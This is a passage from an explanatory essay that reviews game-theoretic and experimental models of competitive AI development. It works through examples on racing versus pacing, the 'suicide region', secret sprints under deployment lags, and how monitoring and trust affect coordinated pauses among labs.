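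Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources are more likely to reduce risk when there are few firms, because they can spend more on safety as well as on speed. So a limit on compute could increase the risk in an industry with only two or three serious competitors. The researchers also see a case for a publicly funded project that puts safety first, because private firms might respond by being more careful.

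In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. Players in the model compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding a second player creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. A plausible reason is that when there are many players, each has only a small chance of winning the prize and so gives up less by holding back.

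The two results can both be right because they describe different kinds of danger. One concerns splitting a fixed supply of chips among more labs, and the other concerns adding a lab when many are already close to disaster. In both, a second competitor makes things worse. Neither result gives much support to breaking up a leading lab for safety, but a merger that reduces five labs to four is harder to judge.

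### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

A lab might race because it wants to win, or because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Like the work on dividing compute, the paper assumes that an 18-month path to systems that outperform top experts carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and half of its value depends on who arrives first. If a common rule held all three to the pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

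At racing speed, delaying deployment by one more month would reduce the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for the other labs' losses explain why a lab would reject a month's delay that reduced the hazard by up to about 0.0075. Competition for the prize has to explain the rest. Averaged over two methods of calculation, this competition accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule.

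That figure partly follows from Gan's assumption that the labs put half their compute into capability research, since Gan chose how strongly the contest rewards speed to produce that split. The calculation therefore shows that if labs believe the danger is 75% and race anyway, the prize must matter a great deal to them. But they may believe the danger is much lower, and at 25% the contest's share falls to 44%.

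Gan also considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research advances the frontier for all of them, so labs slow down to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases come late and leave things out, and that rivals abroad can read them.

### When waiting makes the technology safer

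In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team chooses its precautions once and can't learn anything by waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states decide in each period whether to use a new technology or wait until they understand it better. There are three levels of knowledge, and each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. At the top level, a state can use the technology safely. Before that, it can use the most powerful version it can build or, once it reaches the second level, a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states, and both consider it worse than losing.

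In the model, making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, the leader is at the second level, the laggard is at the first, enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25% chance per period of moving up. If using the most powerful available version carries a 21% risk of disaster, both states wait, and they use only the weaker version if they draw level. Under these assumptions, the chance that the race ends in disaster is just under 4%.

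If safety research cuts the 21% risk to between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits while the leader uses the weaker version, and the overall chance of disaster is around 9%. But if research cuts it to 16%, using the most powerful version becomes tempting enough that both states do it at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17%. Researchers call this risk compensation, and it also happens when drivers get better brakes and then drive faster.

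Once both states are using the most powerful version, further safety improvements do reduce the risk, because neither state has a riskier version to switch to. The exact thresholds mean little because they come from invented numbers, and the calculation assumes that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available. Still, the result is a good reason to ask how developers will respond to a safety improvement, as well as how much safer it makes a given system.

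The other main finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and very hostile laggard cuts corners, because it will probably lose if it waits. Stafford and his co-authors suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to catch up with an American weapon, whereas Russia might. When a capable and very hostile laggard draws level, the shared risk falls. This is a useful correction to Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model a smaller lead is never safer.

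Developers can also learn from each other's releases. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can either deploy now, which reveals whether their technology is safe, or test it privately for one period. If the two technologies are similar and private tests are poor, each firm may prefer to let the other deploy first and learn from the result. Both can then wait longer than would be best for their joint profits. This is the opposite of preemption, but it requires that the waiting firm survive any harm from the first deployment, which rules out a disaster that ruins both firms the first time.

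### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large possible disaster won't make a developer wait if the disaster would hit everyone equally. This differs from what the economics of real options would suggest. A firm that can invest now or later has a real option, and the right to wait is worth more when the future is uncertain, so the risk of disaster should make a developer wait.

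Let V be the value of the AI to whoever deploys it first, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the harm that a disaster does to each player. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

Suppose π is 80%, D is 20, I is 1 and V is 4. The leader's expected payoff is 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 and the follower's is −4, so leading is better by 2.2. If D were 200, the payoffs would be −37.8 and −40, and leading would still be better by 2.2, because the disaster term is the same for both players and cancels out.

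Leading is better than following whenever V is above I/π, which is 1.25 here. But leading is better than nobody deploying only when V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which is 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse disaster widens the region, which extends from 1.25 to 51.25 when D is 200.

The pressure to deploy early grows if each lab thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a lab believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. With D at 20, that 10-point difference gives deploying first an extra benefit of 2, which is more than the cost of deployment. The lab would therefore deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying first. Tan finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

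The arithmetic is right, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper suggests, because it compares only leading with following, and a player follows only if its rival deploys. If the rival also holds back, the player gets 0 instead of the −1.8 it would get by deploying. Suppose a player believes that, if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability q. With D at 20, waiting is worth −4q, so the player should deploy only if q is above 45%. With D at 200, q has to be above 94.5%. The size of the disaster stops affecting the decision only when each player is certain that the other will deploy.

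Tan describes a race already under way and assumes that the rival will accelerate by default. That may be a fair description of 2026, but if so, certainty about the rival's acceleration causes the problem, and anything that weakens that certainty would help. The same reasoning applies to Tan's claim that a smaller AI disaster, a "warning shot", wouldn't slow the race. It could slow the race if it convinced each side that the other was now frightened enough to wait, but not if it only made leaders think that a catastrophe would be worse.

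Tan proposes two remedies that change the payoffs, one of which is to make a developer put up money that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. Tan sets the amount at 2D so that the developer takes account of both players' losses, though half of that would be enough to close the suicide region. Tan accepts that nobody could post a bond for the end of the world, so this remedy is more useful for smaller disasters. People may also respond less to personal risk than the theory predicts, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* often chose unsafe development even when it was most dangerous for themselves.

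The other remedy is to share the AI's value. In the example with D at 20, the region disappears if the follower is guaranteed 44% of that value. A state that expected to win would be unlikely to agree to a split this close to equal.

### RAND's test for whether to accelerate

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. In the model, exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by c.

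Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 30%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, and winning is worth 60 more than losing, so the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If c is smaller than the gain, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, both staying at the baseline is also an equilibrium, and the problem becomes one of trust.

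In the model, accelerating also brings a gain of 12 if the rival is already accelerating, because it raises the country's chance of winning from 30% to 50%. But accelerating adds the loss c only if the rival would have held back, since otherwise both countries will suffer it anyway. A country should therefore hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than 12/c.

| Beliefs | Gain from accelerating | Shared cost, c | What the country should do |
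|---|---|---|---|
| First place worth 100, second 40; slower country wins 30% of the time | 12 | 5 | Accelerate, whatever the rival does |
| Same, but second place is worth 80 | 4 | 5 | Hold back if more than 80% sure of the rival |
| Same as the first row, but the slower country wins 45% of the time | 3 | 5 | Hold back if more than 60% sure of the rival |
| Same as the first row, but the danger is greater | 12 | 20 | Hold back if more than 60% sure of the rival |

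The answer in the first row reverses if the developer comes to believe that losing is tolerable, that haste barely improves its odds, or that haste is very dangerous. People arguing about racing usually focus on the danger. The claims in the middle two rows may be easier to establish, because they concern things we can partly observe, such as how well second-placed developers do and how much time a lab saves by skipping tests.

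The table also shows why Tan's result is so bleak. A player that is certain its rival will accelerate thinks it can't add to the danger by accelerating too, so it considers only the gain.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the prize and the danger alike. If the countries disagree, the more confident one can decide the outcome. Suppose the United States puts c at 20 and China puts it at 5. China will accelerate regardless, and if the United States knows this, it should accelerate too, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. Persuading only one government of the danger may therefore not stop either country from accelerating.

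The model also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. If the second country's acceleration added to the danger, that country would have some reason to hold back even when its rival was accelerating.

### Is there one finish line and one winner?

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Tan, and RAND, the race ends when one player builds the decisive AI. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing. Neither assumption describes the AI industry in 2026. The leading model changes often, several labs earn billions at the same time, and Chinese labs reach the same capabilities some months later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits throughout the race, so they have future profits to lose.

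If the race is a series of small contests, each one gives a developer much less reason to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, a developer with a lead of 0.1 takes one-tenth of full precautions when enmity is 1, but full precautions when enmity is 0.1. However, the small risks from many contests add up.

The winner doesn't have to take everything for preemption to occur. Choi and colleagues let the first firm to deploy keep a share k of the market after its rival arrives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is unsafe, private tests are perfect, and an unsafe release would cost a firm 4.5 times what a safe one earns in a period. Releasing early is then a losing bet in itself, and both firms would do better to test first. If the correlation between their technologies is 0.5 and they value the two periods equally, their formula gives three outcomes:

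- Both firms wait if the early firm would keep less than about 57% of the market.
- Between 57% and 64%, each releases early only if it expects the other to.
- Above 64%, both release early whatever they expect.

So a market-share advantage of 64 to 36, well short of winner-takes-all, can be enough to cause a race that both firms regret. The outcome also depends heavily on liability. If an unsafe release cost 6 times the profit instead of 4.5, no market share would make early release a dominant strategy, meaning the better choice whatever the rival does. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm, so the result applies better to a faulty product than to a loss of control.

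A single finish line becomes more plausible if AI takes over AI research and a lead begins to compound. Developers can't tell in advance which release would start this, so they have to act on a guess, and that guess can change the result of RAND's test. Suppose first place is worth 60 more than second if the next system starts a lasting lead, but only 5 more if it is an ordinary release. With x at 30% and c at 5, a country should accelerate whatever its rival does if it thinks the next system has more than about a 36% chance of starting a lasting lead.

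*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that otherwise responsible actors could cut corners for fear that the winner would turn its lead into a decisive advantage.

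## When does patience pay in a race that continues?

In practice, a developer can slow down, watch its rival for a few months, and speed up again if the rival doesn't slow down too. It therefore loses less from failed restraint than if it had to choose once between hurrying and waiting. Each side can also threaten to race if the other does. Fudenberg and Koh worked out when this is enough to make profit-seeking firms hold back. They studied firms that can change speed at any moment in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, and also studied firms that can never restart once they have stopped in *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

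### Speed, safety and shared danger

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so racing for two time units and then running at half speed for two more adds 3 units. A time unit could be a year or a decade, since only the relative size of the rates matters.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can currently handle. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A firm that paces moves along the threshold at speed g, while a firm that races pulls away from it at speed 1 − g. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard, which may rise as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

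Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). α measures how fast the firm's own progress raises its profits, and β measures how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the firms' profits grow at a rate of 1 when both race and 0.5 when both pace. Pacing together reduces growth by (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5, which is worthwhile if the hazard it avoids is above 0.5. A leader that paces while its rival races gives up more growth, (1 − g)α = 1, because the rival doesn't slow down in return. Pacing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.

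These are the two cut-offs in the main theorem:

| Hazard | In this example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

If the hazard changes during the race, the theorem uses the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the changing hazard. The table assumes that firms respond only to current capabilities and the current safety threshold. If firms could also remember and punish past behaviour, the first cut-off would be no lower, because a firm can always guarantee itself the value of racing.

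### Why one firm can't end the race alone

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the discount rate, r, is 3. For each unit of current profit, pacing together forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4, and racing together is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. Both firms would prefer pacing together to racing together, but racing together is also an equilibrium.

Now put one firm at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1, and suppose it slows to pace while its rival keeps racing. The rival catches up after 0.2 time units. Meanwhile the leader is safe but its profits don't grow, because the rival's progress cancels out its own. If the rival then races on, the leader has to race too, and its slowdown was worth

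(1 − e^(−0.6))/3 + e^(−0.6) × 0.345 = 0.340.

Racing from the start would have been worth 0.345, slightly more than the slowdown. But if the rival paces once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. The rival races in both cases while it is behind, so racing to catch up is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

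A leader has to give up its lead to reach this outcome, which may not be worthwhile if the lead is large. In this example, a leader at the threshold lets its rival catch up only if the lead is below about 0.29. With a larger lead, the wait for joint pacing is so long that the leader prefers to race forever.

Firms can also leave it too late to slow down. Suppose two level firms are already above the safety threshold and pause until safety catches up. The system they have built remains dangerous during the pause, and their profits don't grow. If the pause has to last w time units, it is worth

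(1 − e^(−3.9w))/3.9 + 0.4e^(−3.9w).

This is more than racing's 0.345 only if w is below about 0.12. Firms that would have to wait longer keep racing, even though they would have been willing to pace if they had started at the threshold.

### The effect of patience

If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patient firms are no more willing to pace than impatient ones, because the discount rate doesn't affect the cut-offs. Pacing then gives up the same amount of growth for the same amount of safety at every date, so it doesn't matter how much weight a firm gives to later dates.

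Patience matters if the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety. An impatient firm cares mostly about the early part of the race, when the hazard is still low. A patient one also takes account of the more dangerous part that follows. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 6.41 for each unit of capability above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh chose this slope to give an effective hazard of 0.9 at a discount rate of 3, and their formula gives these results for other rates:

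| Discount rate | Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.26 | Only pacing |
| 3 | 0.90 | Both racing and pacing |
| 8 | 0.41 | Only racing |

The technology is equally dangerous in all three rows. Anything that makes a lab need money soon, such as a large commitment to buy compute, could therefore make pacing harder to sustain even if its managers fully understand the danger.

But even patient firms that cooperate perfectly may not choose the safest path. If the discount rate and a constant hazard add up to less than α and the hazard is between the two cut-offs, the firms can do better by taking turns than by pacing. One races while the other waits, then they swap, and each threatens to race forever if the other breaks the pattern. With a discount rate of 1.2 and a hazard of 0.6, for example, both could earn more this way than by pacing, while accepting some risk of disaster.

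### The effect of faster safety progress

Firms give up less by pacing when safety progress is faster, because those that stay at the threshold can grow faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing is the only equilibrium at a hazard of 0.9. If g falls to 0.05, the cut-offs rise to 0.95 and 1.9, and racing is the only equilibrium at the same hazard.

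Faster safety progress can also make racing less dangerous, since firms don't get as far ahead of the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this effect never outweighs the benefit to pacing, but it can nearly cancel it. With a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that rises steadily from zero, racing remains an equilibrium at g = 0.5 if the hazard rises by less than about 7.5 per unit of capability. As g approaches 1, that limit falls only to 4. Even safety research that almost keeps up with the fastest possible development may therefore not end the race.

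### What is a secret sprint worth?

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Real labs use some systems internally for months before anyone outside sees them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag, L. A new system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only L time units after a firm develops it.

This gives a firm time to cheat. Suppose both firms have agreed to pace and one secretly starts to race. By the time its rival sees the first result, the cheating firm is ahead by (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because both have the same top speed.

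With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9, count time from the moment the cheat deploys its first faster system. For the next L time units, the rival's deployed systems still improve at the slow pace. The cheat's profits grow at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate plus the hazard gives 3 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 2.4, the rate at which the value of its profits declines. Once the rival's own faster systems appear, profits grow at only 1, and the rate becomes 2.9. The sprint is therefore worth

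(1 − e^(−2.4L))/2.4 + e^(−2.4L)/2.9.

Honest pacing is worth 0.4. The sprint is worth the same when e^(−2.4L) = 0.232, which gives a lag L of about 0.61. At a lag of 0.25, the sprint is worth 0.377, so neither firm gains by cheating. At a lag of 1, it is worth 0.410, so each firm would cheat, and neither can rely on the other to pace. At a lag of 0.61, the cheating firm gets a lead of 0.30, which makes its profits 36% higher than in a level race as long as no disaster occurs.

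The longest lag at which pacing survives depends heavily on the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile, firms need to learn about each other's progress almost immediately. When the danger is very large, a firm wouldn't want to sprint even if nobody ever found out.

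We can't tell from these figures whether the lags at real labs are short enough. If a time unit is one year, the limit of 0.61 is about seven months, but a discount rate of 3 would then mean a firm values next year's profits at only 5% of this year's. If it is five years, the limit is about three years, the discount rate is 60% a year, and the hazard is 18% a year.

The assumption that a model creates no danger before deployment is also questionable, because labs can use unreleased models to automate their own research. If internal use is dangerous, a secret sprint is less tempting, because the lab that cheats faces the danger before it earns anything extra. But its rival would unknowingly face the danger too.

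Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the lab. This would let rivals respond sooner without forcing anyone to release a model early. The evaluator would have to see all of the lab's important work, and rivals would have to believe its reports.

### How far do firms go before they stop for good?

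In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms race at full speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from advancing the technology, as if disaster would strike at some unknown level of capability. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

Fudenberg and Koh find an upper limit on how far the leading firm goes. A firm that always believes its rival is about to stop overestimates the profits from going further, because it expects to gain a lead. With the same kind of profits as before, it stops when the hazard reaches α. If firms are rational and immediately see when a rival stops, no equilibrium takes the technology beyond that point.

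A firm that reaches the limit will stop if its rival has stopped, because even a growing lead is no longer worth the danger. The rival knows this, so it can stop first and expect the firm to follow at once. Both would rather stop together than continue together, so both stop.

Even so, the firms go further than is good for them. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.25, and suppose the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate of 1. The best joint plan is to stop when the hazard reaches α − β = 0.25, after 0.92 time units, with a 14% chance of a disaster by then. But each firm ignores the harm its progress does to the other's profits, so they stop only when the hazard reaches 0.5, after 1.61 time units. Competition thus more than doubles the chance of a disaster, to 33%, although both firms see everything and neither breaks a promise.

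There is also a lower limit, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The two limits are the same in this example, but they can differ when firms compete for market share. In one of the paper's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with technology, and the limits are about 1.9 and 3.5 time units. If the firms always split the prize equally, both limits would be 1.0.

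### Finding out too late

A promise to stop when a rival stops is much less valuable if news of the stop arrives late. Until then, the firm that stopped falls behind and still faces the danger its rival is creating. To isolate this effect, Fudenberg and Koh fix the hazard at 1, with a discount rate of 0.1 and the same α and β. The hazard is now above α, so either firm would stop immediately if it knew the other had.

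For each unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone is worth 0.74 if the rival never notices. Suppose the rival races until it learns that the other firm has stopped. If that news takes more than 15 time units to arrive on average, stopping alone is worth less than continuing to race, and racing forever is an equilibrium. Both firms stopping is still an equilibrium, but neither firm can bring it about alone.

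A limit of 15 is surprisingly high, because at a hazard of 1 the rival has only a 1 in 16 chance of learning of the stop before a disaster. Stopping first is still worth considering because a successful stop is worth so much more than a continuing race. So if two firms trust each other to respond, fairly poor monitoring can be enough.

When news arrives faster, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would prefer the other to stop first, because the one that stops later gains a small lead while the news travels. Both may therefore delay stopping, in what game theorists call a war of attrition. Once monitoring is good enough, the average delay is at most roughly proportional to the time news takes to arrive.

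### What if a rival might never stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh model this problem by assuming that each firm may be a type that never stops, whatever its rival does. In their model, trust is the probability that the rival is willing to stop.

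If news takes 2 time units to arrive on average, the example has three zones:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Nobody ever stops, and a disaster is certain |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may all stop at once, or nobody may ever stop |
| Above about 17% | Two willing firms may still race forever, but the chance of this is limited |

In the high-trust zone, that limit falls quickly as trust rises. If each firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is willing, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

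The thresholds are low because, at a hazard of 1, a firm that races on has very little to lose by stopping. When the technology is less dangerous, firms need more trust before they will stop. At a hazard of 0.6, for example, the paper's formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster unless the chance that the rival is willing exceeds about 38%.

### Why more transparency can hurt

Firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Faster news of a stop helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it makes an agreed date harder to keep, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other has stopped. If proof arrives quickly, a firm loses little by waiting for it before stopping, and it avoids falling behind if the rival never stops. When both firms reason this way,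 neither stops.

Suppose there is an 8.3% chance that the rival is willing to stop. In the example with a hazard of 1, the options are worth:

| Average delay of news | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof, then stop | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

(The middle two options assume that a willing rival keeps its side of the plan, by stopping on the agreed date or by following when it hears.)

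With a delay of 4, a firm does best to stop as agreed. With a delay of 1, it would rather wait for proof, so the agreement collapses. Stopping first is also still worse than racing, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first is slightly better than racing forever, so racing forever is no longer certain. But the guarantee just past the threshold is very weak, and two willing firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%.

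For this level of trust, better monitoring does harm when it brings the average delay below about 2.3, and starts to help again only below about 0.56. But in this example, the effect arises only when the chance that a rival is willing is between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news doesn't create a zone in which disaster is certain. Below about 5%, even instant news doesn't make anyone stop.

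Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the paper in his newsletter *Import AI 468* that a slowdown would need both openness about AI development and tools to check what firms report, much as in nuclear arms control. That seems right, and the perverse case is not a good reason to oppose monitoring. It does suggest that firms should agree in advance when each will stop, and should not assume that slightly better monitoring will make the agreement easier to keep.

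### Does the danger continue during a pause?

A pause is much more valuable in *Racing to Ruin* than in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In the August version of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh write that the risk disappears as soon as all firms have stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a system that is ahead of safety research remains dangerous until that research catches up.

*Racing to Ruin* also sketches a case in which the danger never goes away, so stopping only keeps a firm from adding to the existing hazard. The upper limit is now the point where α no longer exceeds the increase in the hazard per unit of capability, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose α is 0.25, the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard rises by 0.2 per unit of capability. At a hazard of 0.5, the fraction is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 1, it is 0.2/1.1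 = 0.18, so the firm continues. The firm is less cautious when the hazard is higher because it has less of a future to protect.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a greater hazard always favours pacing because, although the danger also continues during a pause, safety research eventually removes it. Whether danger makes profit-seeking firms more careful may therefore depend on whether they expect safety work to catch up with existing systems. A lab can withdraw or repair a model that only it controls, but not copies that others have stolen or downloaded, so it is more plausible that safety work will fail to catch up with those.

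AI labs can also resume work after a pause, but *Racing to Ruin* assumes that firms can't. Without that assumption, its upper limit would no longer hold. The threat to resume might persuade firms to stop earlier, but it might also keep them racing past the limit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is therefore the better guide to temporary pauses.

### More rivals, unequal compute and chosen safety work

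Most of these results are for two firms. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh extend the upper limit to any number of firms, provided each sees immediately when another stops, but they don't extend the results on slow news or trust. More rivals would probably make trust harder, because the danger remains if even one firm carries on. If a lab has four rivals and thinks each is independently 80% likely to stop, it should put the chance that all four stop at only 41%.

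Both papers also give the firms the same top speed, although labs have very different amounts of compute. This matters because a threat to race works only if the firm making it can race. Suppose, in the earlier example with a hazard of 0.9, that the weaker firm can't go faster than 0.5, the speed of safety progress. For a leader at the threshold, pacing and keeping its lead would be worth 0.4, but racing would be worth 1/(3 − 1.5 + 0.9) = 0.417, because the weaker firm couldn't speed up in response. The leader would therefore race, even though it would pace if it faced a rival with the same top speed and expected that rival to pace too.

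In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study unequal rivals. They find that a leader can sometimes share other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and that both can have good reason to keep the bargain. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this works only if the gap between them is in a middle range. The bargain gives the laggard a reason to hold back, but the problem in the example above is that the leader won't wait.

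Firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers also cannot choose how much safety research to do. If more safety research raised g from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the value of pacing would rise from 0.4 to 0.455 for each firm, a gain of about 14%. Both firms would gain this much whoever paid for the research, so each would prefer the other to pay.

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues lets firms divide their resources between speed and safety, though they can't adjust as they go. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a more hopeful result from that work. If one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This is consistent with the failed slowdown in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the rival was going to race whatever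 the leader did. It suggests that a leader's slowdown has a better chance of working if rivals respond to it and believe it will last.

Finally, both papers assume that firms agree on the hazard. Suppose one firm in the worked example thinks the constant hazard is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.4. By its own estimate, the second firm gets 0.417 from racing and 0.4 from pacing, so it will race however patient or trustworthy its rival is. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because neither firm is hiding anything. To choose pacing, the second firm would need evidence that the hazard is higher than it thinks.

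## What do people and AI models do when they play a development race?

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models always work out their best move, but real decision-makers may not. Researchers have therefore had people and language models play simplified development races. Much of this work builds on *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models when competing developers skip safety precautions and when doing so leaves them worse off as a group.

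### How the length of the race changes the result

In the model, two developers choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development costs 1 unit and moves a developer one step forward. Unsafe development costs nothing and moves it further, say 1.5 steps. The two also share a benefit of 4 units each round, in proportion to their speeds. With these numbers, which later experiments used, a developer earns the following per round:

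| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

For example, if only one developer is unsafe, it gets 1.5/2.5 of the 4 units, or 2.4. The other gets 1.6 and pays 1 for safety.

The first developer to complete a fixed number of steps wins a large prize, and two developers who finish together split it equally. A developer that wins through unsafe development may suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns most per round, so if two strategies earn the same total, the one that finishes sooner is more likely to be copied.

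In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so if p is the chance of a setback, they earn 1.5(1 − p) times as much per round. Both developers therefore do better if both are unsafe than if both are safe, as long as p is below 33%.

An individual developer has a stronger reason to hurry. Suppose its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and let half the prize, won at safe speed, be worth 1. Safe development earns 1 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe development earns 3(1 − p) against a safe rival, because it wins the whole prize at 1.5 times the speed, and 1.5(1 − p) against an unsafe one. Unsafe development is therefore better on average when 4.5(1 − p) > 1, or p < 78%. For any speed s, the two thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s).

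In a very long race, the prize is spread over so many rounds that it hardly matters. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − p), so unsafe development is better for both if p is below 50%. But a long race also gives a developer time to respond to its rival. It can start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against a rival that is always unsafe, a copier stays just behind, earns almost 2 per round and avoids the setback, which only the winner risks. If a developer is equally likely to meet a copier or an always-unsafe rival, it earns 1.5 per round on average by copying and 2(1 − p) by always being unsafe, so copying is better if p is above 25%.

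| | Haste spreads and is better for both | Private and collective interest differ | Safety spreads and is better for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short race | Below 33% | 33% to 78%: haste spreads, but safety would be better for both | Above 78% |
| Long race | Below 25% | 25% to 50%: safety spreads, but haste would be better for both | Above 50% |

These figures assume that nobody catches and punishes unsafe developers. The long-race figures also assume that safe developers retaliate by copying an unsafe rival. If they never did, unsafe development would do better than safe development in a long race at risks up to 64%.

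The journal version, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), concludes that regulating every race could do harm, because some long races need more risk-taking. It finds similar results with more than two developers, and when a setback hits the whole group instead of one developer. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advise regulators to estimate how long each race will last, and expect the races that will end soonest to need regulation most.

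That advice is hard to follow in AI, where a long series of product releases could turn into a short race if one lab automates its research. The model also includes only the developers' earnings. If a setback would hurt the public too, rushing is worthwhile in fewer cases than the table suggests.

### People in a short race

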